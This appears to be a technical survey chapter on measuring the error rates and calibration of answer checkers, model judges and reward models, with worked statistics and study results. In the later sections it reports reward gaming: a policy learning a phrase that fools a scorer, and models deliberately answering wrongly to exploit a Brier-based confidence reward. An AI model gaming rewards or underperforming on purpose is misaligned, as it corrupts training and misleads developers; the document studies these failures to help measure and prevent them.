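In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a small general model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as a verifier of answers to DeepScaleR questions. Its precision was 0.979 on all the answers but 0.70 on those that a rule-based checker had rejected. Only about 7% of the rejected answers were right, but they were also harder to judge, so the low base rate explains only part of the drop.

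### Agreement beyond chance

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the oracle's label. It is 0.925 when half the answers are right and 0.905 when a tenth are. The second figure is only slightly better than the 0.90 a scorer would get by rejecting every answer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $A$, with the agreement $A_c$ that two independent labelers would reach by chance if they accepted answers at the same rates as the scorer and the oracle:

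$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

When a tenth of the answers are right, the scorer accepts 18.5% of all answers and the oracle accepts 10%. By chance, they would both accept $0.185 \times 0.1$ of the answers and both reject $0.815 \times 0.9$, so $A_c = 0.752$ and $\kappa = (0.905-0.752)/(1-0.752) = 0.617$. When half the answers are right, $\kappa$ is 0.85, the same as J. The two measures are always equal at that base rate but can differ at others, so kappas from test sets with different base rates aren't directly comparable. Kappa doesn't depend on which labeler is treated as the oracle, which makes it useful for comparing two human experts.

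| Measure | Question it answers | Half right | A tenth right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | What share of right answers does the scorer accept? | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | What share of wrong answers does it reject? | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | What share of accepted answers are right? | 0.905 | 0.514 |
| Accuracy | What share of all verdicts match the oracle's? | 0.925 | 0.905 |
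| Youden's J | How much more often does it accept a right answer than a wrong one? | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement with the oracle exceed chance? | 0.85 | 0.617 |

### Ranking accuracy

All of these measures require a verdict, so a scorer that outputs a number needs a threshold to convert its score into one. Ranking accuracy, which needs no threshold, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the scorer gives the right answer the higher score. A scorer that guesses at random would average 0.5.

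The result depends on whether both answers in a pair must belong to the same question. The earlier scorer gave the right and wrong answers 5 and 4 on question A, and 2 and 1 on question B. It ranks every same-question pair correctly, but only three out of four pairs if they can mix questions, because the wrong answer to A outscores the right answer to B. Same-question pairs are the appropriate test for best-of-n selection, and mixed pairs are appropriate for a scorer whose users will apply one threshold to every question.

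A scorer that ranks most pairs correctly can still be too inaccurate for best-of-n selection with many candidates. If it ranks 95% of pairs correctly and a question has one right answer among 99 wrong ones, about five wrong answers will outscore the right one on average. Success then depends on how many wrong answers get the highest scores. Gupta and Joshi cite theoretical work that found that tests with few candidates cannot predict this.

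### Errors of rule-based checkers

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 labels, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.93. The researchers then ran three widely used checkers on the answers written by a strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and repeated the test on general science questions.

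| Checker | Lowest precision, mathematics | Average recall, mathematics | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| math-verify | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The Verl checker mainly compares strings, while the other two can interpret formulas. All three had their lowest mathematics recall on the hardest set, Skywork-OR1, where Verl rejected 22% of correct answers. A kappa of 0.93 means GPT-4o and the human annotators disagreed on a few percent of the labels, so the difference between a precision of 0.99 and 1.00 is too small to interpret.

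Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are right. On Skywork-OR1, math-verify had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877. If two thirds of the answers were right, these figures imply that it accepted about 2% of wrong answers. If the policy were right only a tenth of the time, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.82.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured false negatives without labels. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end, so any checker that rejects a rewrite must be wrong. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The lowest figure came from the math-verify library when set to read plain expressions. The same library accepted 79.9% when set to read LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for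 mathematics, and the two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of those under the LaTeX setting, so simple text cleanup should prevent many. But Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, and models don't produce every kind equally often, so the percentages don't estimate a checker's sensitivity on a policy's real answers.

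One of the four configurations compares answers first as strings, then as numbers, then as symbolic expressions. It returned a verdict on 87.3% of the rewrites and accepted all of those, so its failures were all crashes or timeouts. An ordinary accuracy figure would count these together with wrong verdicts, although a developer would fix the two differently.

The same configuration also had a systematic false positive. It tolerates a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin gave it answers that were off by one. It accepted none of them when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more, so the average false positive rate of 16.0% does not describe either group of questions.

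### Errors of model judges

Model judges more often make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements from several studies, including these three. The last column is calculated from their error rates.

| Verifier | Tested on | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
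| Language model as verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Right answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The language model accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones more often than the rule-based checker did. The reward model is an exception to the pattern, since it rejected many right answers and accepted few wrong ones. However, the wrong answers it was tested on were artificial and may have been easier to spot than a policy's real mistakes.

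Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. Unit tests, for instance, are rule-based but tend to accept too much, because a wrong program can pass every test that the test writer thought of. The original tests of MBPP, a programming benchmark, accepted 15.3% of samples that a larger set of tests rejected. When researchers inspected such cases, only about half of the programs were wrong, so the larger set made mistakes too. In another study, a language model wrote new tests to repair faulty ones, and 61.9% of its tests wrongly rejected a known correct solution.

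### Two benchmarks named VerifyBench

Two research groups have published benchmarks called VerifyBench, and both test scorers that compare an answer with a reference. (VerifierBench, the test set for CompassVerifier, is a third benchmark.)

For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answered each one, using 4,553 tokens on average. Two annotators labeled every answer and a third person reviewed the labels. About 45% of the answers were right.

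Li and colleagues compared trained verifiers with general models. When each model saw the whole response and had to give an immediate verdict, the largest xVerify model had an accuracy of 91.0% and a recall of 84.8%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, was less accurate, at 83.5%, but had a higher recall, at 93.7%. With 45% of the answers right, these figures imply that xVerify accepted about 4% of wrong answers and Qwen about 25%, which gives J values of roughly 0.8 and 0.7. In mathematics, however, xVerify recognized only 54.1% of right answers, while Qwen recognized 92.0%.

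Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers consistently lead in accuracy, but their results include an exception. When models could write up to about 4,000 tokens before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B, a general model, reached 91.1% accuracy and 93.7% recall, slightly ahead of the best xVerify model on both measures. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's recall fell from 93.7% to 75.9% with the higher limit. An error rate therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt and output limit, and a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

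Yan and colleagues published the other VerifyBench in 2026. Gupta and Joshi report that general models lost about 20 points of accuracy on its hard items, while the best systems lost 8. They also describe an experiment in which training a policy with judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

These thresholds are only a rough guide because they don't cover the range between 81% and 92%. Higher accuracy on a test set also doesn't always improve training by a matching amount. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which xVerify was much more accurate than math-verify as a classifier but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

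### Correcting a judge's average

Developers also use model judges to estimate what share of a model's answers are right. The share that the judge accepts is usually a biased estimate, but a developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct it.

Let $a$ be the share of answers that the judge accepts and $b$ the share that are in fact right. The accepted answers consist of right answers that the judge recognized and wrong answers that it let through:

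$$a = \text{Se}\cdot b + (1-\text{Sp})(1-b) = (1-\text{Sp}) + J\,b$$

Solving for $b$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$b = \frac{a + \text{Sp} - 1}{J}$$

Its name comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for model judges.

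Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 accepts 70% of a model's answers. Then $J = 0.75$ and $b = (0.70 + 0.80 - 1)/0.75 = 0.667$, so about 66.7% of the answers are right. Of 1,000 answers, about 667 would then be right, and the judge would accept about 633 of these and 67 of the 333 wrong ones, which matches the 70% acceptance rate.

This judge's raw average is too high when a model gets fewer than 80% of answers right, because the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects. At 80% the two kinds of error cancel, and above 80% wrongful rejections outnumber wrongful acceptances, so the average is too low. The raw averages therefore make the gap between a weak model and a strong one look smaller than it is.

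In practice, nobody knows the judge's exact sensitivity and specificity. Developers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both the oracle and the judge have labeled. If the set contains $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong answers and the judge alone rates $n$ further answers, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + (1-b)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + b^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right]$$

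The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty from the answers that only the judge rated, and the other two come from the calibration set. The $J^2$ in front makes the correction unstable. Dividing by it multiplies the variance by 1.8 when $J$ is 0.75 and by 25 when $J$ is 0.2. When $J$ is zero, the judge accepts the same share of answers however many are right, so its average contains no information about $b$ and the formula divides zero by zero.

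Instead of using the correction, a developer can ignore the judge and estimate the share of right answers directly from the oracle's labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies that J must be at least 0.71, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses to the same prompt. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

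### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts and the oracle's labels differently. It starts from the share of right answers in the calibration set and adjusts it according to how the judge rated the other answers. The version called PPI++ uses the formula

$$\hat b = \bar O_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{cal}})$$

where $\bar O_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of calibration answers that the oracle accepted, and $a_{\text{cal}}$ and $a_{\text{test}}$ are the shares that the judge accepted in the calibration set and among the other answers. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the judge counts. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the oracle's labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the original form of the method. The value that minimizes the variance is

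$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{b(1-b)\,J}{a(1-a)}$$

where $m$ is the size of the calibration set. Suppose the judge from the last example rates 1,000 answers and accepts 70% of them. The oracle labels another 200 and finds 63% right, while the judge accepts 67% of those. The judge's verdicts suggest that the 200 were slightly harder than average, so PPI++ raises the estimate. Here $\lambda^*$ is about 0.66, and the result is $0.63 + 0.66 \times (0.70-0.67) = 0.65$.

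Since J is in the numerator of $\lambda^*$, a useless judge gets a weight of zero and the estimate uses only the oracle's labels. The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error, calculated from the variance formulas for 200 calibration answers, 1,000 judged answers and a true share of 66.7%. The weak judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6.

| Method | Good judge, J = 0.75 | Weak judge, J = 0.20 |
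|---|---|---|
| Oracle's labels alone | ±6.5 points | ±6.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.6 points | ±37 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 points | ±6.4 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the original form of prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena data, using human labels for 10% of the roughly 400 to 500 comparisons between each pair of models. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% confidence intervals for one model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is most of the range from 0 to 1.

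This comparison assumes that the calibration answers are a random sample of the answers under study. Suppose they come from an older model that was right 40% of the time. The judge would accept 50% of that model's answers, 10 points too many. Prediction-powered inference with $\lambda = 1$ would subtract the same 10 points from the new model's 70% and give 60%, when the true figure is 66.7%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 66.7% because it uses only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are the same for both models in this example. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

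Assuming that a judge has the same error rates on every model can be risky. Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with one set of error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++, calibrated separately on each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

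Fiedler advises developers to report J for each model, and the difference between the two, before they trust a corrected comparison. But this check can miss problems. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the same judge's J didn't differ clearly between them, yet the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. PPI++ did better, but it needs new oracle labels for every model, which is expensive for a developer evaluating many versions.

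### Stronger and changing policies

Test sets usually contain answers from a few models. A scorer that does well on them can do worse on answers from a stronger model, or from the same model later in training. A change in the base rate is enough to change precision, accuracy and kappa, and sensitivity and specificity can change too.

A scorer's sensitivity can fall as models get stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated and easier to write in an unexpected form. Huang and colleagues found that math-verify's sensitivity averaged 0.92 on two reasoning models' answers and was higher on those of weaker models. They attribute the drop to difficult questions that only the stronger models could answer.

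Specificity can fall much further. Gupta and Joshi report a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which a reference-free verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. J can't be higher than specificity, so it was at most 0.17 on the stronger generator's answers. If half of those answers were right and the verifier accepted every right one, its precision would be only 0.55, barely above the 0.50 from accepting every answer. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of right answers to the easiest.

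A likely explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining wrong answers are the hardest for a verifier to recognize. A reference answer should help the verifier somewhat, and Gupta and Joshi treat the loss of specificity in reference-based scorers as a hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues also compared different generators rather than following one policy through training.

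Training adds another problem because it makes accepted answers more common. Suppose a scorer accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase and 4% of other wrong answers. If the phrase appears in 1% of the wrong answers in the test set, the scorer accepts about 5% of wrong answers, so its specificity is 0.95. If the policy learns to put the phrase in half of its wrong answers, the scorer accepts 52% of them and its specificity falls to 0.48, although the scorer has not changed.

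Errors like this can be hard to find with an ordinary test set. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote deliberately bad answers to 471 problems, including some that were little more than a symbol such as an opening brace. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 44.4% of those near-empty answers, although its precision as a verifier was 0.98 on ordinary answers to the same kind of problem.

The reward during training doesn't reveal these errors either, since it counts an accepted wrong answer as a success. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect accepted errors from what is observable during this kind of training. Detecting them requires additional information about which answers are correct, for example from an oracle that checks a sample. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and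 end of training.

Such audits need a fairly large number of labels. If an oracle checks 300 wrong answers and the scorer has rejected them all, the developer can be 95% confident only that the false positive rate is below about 1%. In a training run of 8.2 million answers, like the longest ones by Aggarwal and colleagues, a 1% rate would mean about 41,000 rewarded mistakes if half the answers were wrong.

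## Measuring whether a scorer is too sure of itself

Many scorers output a probability that developers use directly. They may accept answers rated above 0.95, send doubtful ones to an expert, or use the probability as a reward. All of these uses rely on calibration, which means that answers given a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Sensitivity and specificity can't test calibration, because with a threshold of 0.5 they treat an answer rated 0.51 the same as one rated 0.99.

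A scorer is overconfident if its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the actual rates at which the answers are right. For example, it might give 0.95 to answers that are right 80% of the time and 0.05 to answers that are right 20% of the time. Researchers also call a scorer overconfident if its probabilities are too high. For a judge that picks the better of two answers, the two faults usually occur together, because its confidence is the probability that its own choice is right.

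### Three kinds of overconfidence

A scorer that is too sure of its verdicts is easy to confuse with one that rewards confident-sounding answers. The second kind might rate "The capital of Australia is certainly Sydney" above "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney", although both are wrong. Even a scorer trained on comparisons, whose scores aren't probabilities, can favor confident wording.

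The oracle can be overconfident too. Suppose an expert feels certain about all her verdicts but only 85% are right. She labels each answer "right" or "wrong" with no measure of confidence, so a scorer trained on her labels can't learn which verdicts she should have hesitated over. The scorer may predict her verdicts with perfectly calibrated probabilities and still repeat her mistakes.

Each fault needs a different remedy. Developers can correct a scorer's probabilities with a sample of the oracle's labels and train a scorer to stop favoring confident wording. To detect an overconfident oracle, they need evidence from another source.

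### A worked example

Suppose a scorer rates 20 answers, using only three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Answers | Right answers | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 too high |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 too high |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 too low |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the stated probability. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the stated probabilities are too high. Scorers output many different values, so researchers first group the values into bins, often ten of equal width.

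Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\bar o_k - \bar p_k\right|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, $n$ is the total, and $\bar p_k$ and $\bar o_k$ are the average stated probability and the observed rate in that bin. In the example, ECE is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.175$.

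The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the result $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

A right answer rated 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The 20 answers add up to 4.75, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.238. Log loss is the cross-entropy that scorers minimize in training, computed on new answers. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the rating of a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99 increases its Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles its log loss, from 2.3 to 4.6. The scorer in the example has a log loss of 0.707. Lower is better for all three measures.

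### Why ECE alone misleads

Half of the 20 answers are right, so a scorer that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. All its answers fall into one bin, where the stated probability and the observed rate are both 0.5. But its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The next table compares this scorer with the original and with a corrected version that uses the observed rates of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

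| Scorer | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.707 | 0.725 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.205 | 0.599 | 0.725 |

The constant scorer and the corrected scorer have the same ECE, but the corrected scorer has a better Brier score and log loss. The original scorer has a better Brier score than the constant scorer but a worse log loss, because it rated three wrong answers 0.9.

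The Brier score can separate the two good scorers because it measures two things at once. When all answers in a bin have the same rating, it equals

$$\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{base rate}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n}(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{separation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n}(\bar o_k-\bar p_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

where $\bar o$ is the share of all answers that are right. For the original scorer, this is 0.25 − 0.045 + 0.0325 = 0.2375. Correcting the probabilities removes the last term. The constant scorer has no miscalibration either, but it also has no separation between right and wrong answers.

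The same thing happens with real scorers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) compared two scorers built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, each calibrated with 100 labels. Their ECEs on answers from the PPE benchmark were almost identical, at 0.058 and 0.059. But one scorer had a Brier score of 0.184 and ranked a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time, while the other had a Brier score of 0.222 and did so 71% of the time.

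ECE has other weaknesses. It ignores the direction of the gaps, so an overconfident scorer and an underconfident one can have the same ECE. It depends on where the bins begin and end. In small samples, it also tends to be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated scorer. For instance, the observed rate in a bin of five answers must be a multiple of 0.2, so if the answers are all rated 0.7, the two can never match exactly.

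### What a proper scoring rule adds

Suppose a scorer can't distinguish between the answers in a group, and 70% of them are right. If it gives each one a probability $c$ of being right, its average Brier penalty is $0.7(1-c)^2 + 0.3c^2$, which is lowest at $c = 0.7$. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, stating the true rate gives a better average result than stating any other number. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper.

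Some penalties look reasonable but don't reward a scorer for reporting the true probability. If an answer has a 0.7 probability of being marked correct and the scorer reports confidence $c$, the average absolute error is $0.7(1-c) + 0.3c = 0.7 - 0.4c$, which is lowest at $c = 1$. A developer who selected scorers by absolute error would therefore favor overconfident ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not strictly proper either, because a scorer can get a perfect value by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall fraction marked correct.

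Proper rules assume that the model stating the probability can't influence the result. This fails if a model rates its own answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that such a model can then gain by answering wrongly on purpose. If the reward is the negative Brier penalty and the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a serious attempt earns at best −0.25 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, the maximum. Adding 1 point for a right answer fixes this, because a serious attempt then earns 0.25 on average. With log loss, the same bonus is too small, since the attempt earns only $0.5 - 0.693 = -0.193$. Tan and colleagues saw models exploit rewards of this kind on real question sets. A scorer that only rates another model's answers can't do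 this.

### Overconfident judges

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* contains a reliability table for a judge that compared 490 pairs of responses. For each pair, A and B, the judge gave a probability that A was better.

| Average stated probability for A | How often A was better |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.88 | 0.76 |

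The extreme ratings were informative, but the middle ones were close to useless. A was better slightly less often when the judge rated it 0.69 than when the judge rated it 0.43. The average gap between the ratings and how often A was better, counting each bin equally, was 0.12. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also reports the probabilities the judge assigned to the tokens of its verdict. These were worse, with an average gap of 0.27. In the lowest bin, they gave A a 3% chance on average, but A was better 31% of the time.

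Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models as judges on JudgeBench, 350 pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other contains a subtle error. They measured each judge's confidence by asking it for a number from 0 to 100, by running it ten times and taking the share of runs that agreed with the majority, and by reading the token probabilities where these were available.

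| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, ten runs | ECE, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o was right about half the time. If it was overconfident throughout, its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39 means that its stated confidence averaged about 89%. Asking the same question ten times worsened calibration for several judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, because a judge can repeat the same mistake in every run.

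Four of the 14 judges were right less than 45% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from picking at random between two responses. Tian and colleagues don't explain this. If they counted unreadable or inconsistent replies as errors, that would have lowered the judges' accuracy and inflated the measured overconfidence. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the judges that did better than chance, most of which were still overconfident. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't cover the newest judges.

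Weak judges have high ECEs, but they don't necessarily state higher confidence than strong ones. A judge that always states 90% has an ECE of 0.1 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.4 if it is right half the time. Weak judges don't tend to lower their confidence when the questions get harder.

Reward models trained on comparisons can look even more overconfident if a developer treats their scores as probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor put the scores of one such model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, through the sigmoid function. The resulting probability was 0.90 where only 47% of the answers were right. Such scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so this mismatch reflects misuse of the model as much as a fault in it.

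### Step-by-step reward models

Developers often read a step-by-step scorer's rating of an unfinished solution as the probability that the policy will reach the right answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation with six policies and the scorer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They had the policy finish each partial solution several times, compared the final answers with the answer key, and used the share that were correct as an estimate of the true probability.

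The scorer usually overestimated the chance of success. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, overestimates accounted for at least 96% of the squared error for each of the six policies. The table shows three of them, and its last column weights all bins equally.

| Policy | ECE, MATH500 | ECE, AIME | Average gap per bin, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
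| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.355 | 0.389 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.508 | 0.368 |

ECE was higher on AIME than on the easier MATH500 for five of the six policies. The effect of a weaker policy is less consistent. On MATH500, ECE was highest for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves only 23% of the problems in one attempt. On AIME, Llama's ECE was the lowest of the six, although its average gap per bin was the highest. Many of its partial solutions may have been so bad that the scorer correctly gave them low ratings, and these ratings would then have made up most of the weighted average used to calculate ECE.

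A scorer that estimates a partial solution's chance of success can't be calibrated for every model at once. Its input includes the question and the steps so far, but not which model will continue. The same partial solution might have a 90% chance of success with a strong model and a 20% chance with a weak one, yet it gets the same score.

Such errors matter in practice when developers use the ratings to decide how many attempts to make at a question. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a 99% chance of at least one success requires $\ln 0.01/\ln(1-p)$ attempts, rounded up, which is 2 for $p = 0.9$ and 21 for $p = 0.2$. Park and colleagues applied this rule to Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500 with a maximum of 64 attempts per question. With the original ratings, the rule stopped after about one attempt per question and accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 47.6% when all 64 were made. With recalibrated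 ratings, it used 64% of the maximum attempts and accuracy was 46.2%.

### Rewarding confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models prefer answers that express confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took about 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, each with one response the oracle had chosen and one it had rejected. They added a line giving a random confidence rating, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each response, then compared copies of the same response that differed only in this line.

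The reward model ArmoRM scored two copies of each response that differed only in confidence. For chosen responses, it scored the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. For rejected responses, the counts were 2,598 and 374. The quality of the answers can't explain this difference, since the copies were otherwise identical.

The added line could also reverse a correct ranking. Without it, ArmoRM scored the chosen response higher in 2,737 pairs and the rejected one higher in 231. When the line gave the chosen response low confidence and the rejected one high confidence, ArmoRM scored the rejected response higher in 1,754 pairs and the chosen one higher in 1,198. The effect varied between models. A second scorer, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, scored the high-confidence copy of a chosen response above the other copy 1,780 times and below it 1,205 times. The experiment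 didn't test a confident tone, which is less conspicuous than a numerical rating on its own line.

Leng and colleagues then trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. They needed no new labels, because the oracle had already judged the responses and the confidence lines were random. Before this training, the model preferred the high-confidence copy of a rejected response 2,785 times and the low-confidence copy 177 times. Afterwards, it preferred the low-confidence copy 1,855 times and the high-confidence copy 1,127 times.

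A policy trained on the repaired reward model's scores was also better calibrated. Llama3-8B, which had to state its confidence along with its answer, had an ECE of 0.222 on a set of common-sense questions after training with the original reward model and 0.121 after training with the repaired one. Its accuracy was about the same, at 77.5% with the original and 77.1% with the repaired model. Another method leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence line before scoring, then raises the reward for high confidence if the answer scored above the recent average and lowers it if the answer scored below.

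### Repairing the probabilities

The simplest repairs leave the scorer unchanged and adjust its output. Temperature scaling converts a probability to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, divides that by a constant $T$, and converts it back. With $T = 2$, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.05 becomes 0.19, while 0.5 stays the same. This makes extreme probabilities more moderate but can't help a scorer that is too generous at 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it has a second constant:

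$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted both constants for two scorers. For their own scorer, $a$ was 1.04 and $b$ was −0.56, so its ratings were too high but not too extreme. The correction turns 0.95 into 0.92 and 0.80 into 0.71. For the other scorer, which used the token probabilities of an ordinary model, $a$ was 0.72 and $b$ was −0.80, so the correction turns 0.95 into 0.79 and 0.80 into 0.55. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combines the verdicts of many judges using beta calibration, which has a third constant and can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts.

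These adjustments normally don't change the order of the answers, so best-of-n selection returns the same answer as before. They help only where the size of the score matters, as in thresholds, rewards and decisions about when to consult an expert.

A correction fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted theirs on mathematics answers and applied it to four other subjects. In all four, it lowered their own scorer's ECE but raised the other scorer's, in one case from 0.199 to 0.300. Their scorer still had an ECE of 0.142 on programming questions, and another 100 labels from that subject reduced it to 0.090. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies this kind of transfer, notes that the failure can occur even when no policy is trained against the judge.

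Option order causes a different error. A model asked to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" may favor whichever option comes first. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes much of this bias without any labels. If "correct" gets 0.9 when listed first and 0.7 when listed second, the average is 0.8. Skipping this step lowered the token-probability judge's accuracy by 5.4 points on PPE and 8.8 on another benchmark, RM-Bench.

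Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling and similar adjustments often failed on AIME, because one correction can't fit both easy and hard questions. They instead retrained the last layer of the step-by-step scorer for each policy to predict a range for the probability of success. ECE for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME fell from 0.508 to 0.069. Retraining required answers to 500 questions and many sampled continuations, which an answer key can label automatically.

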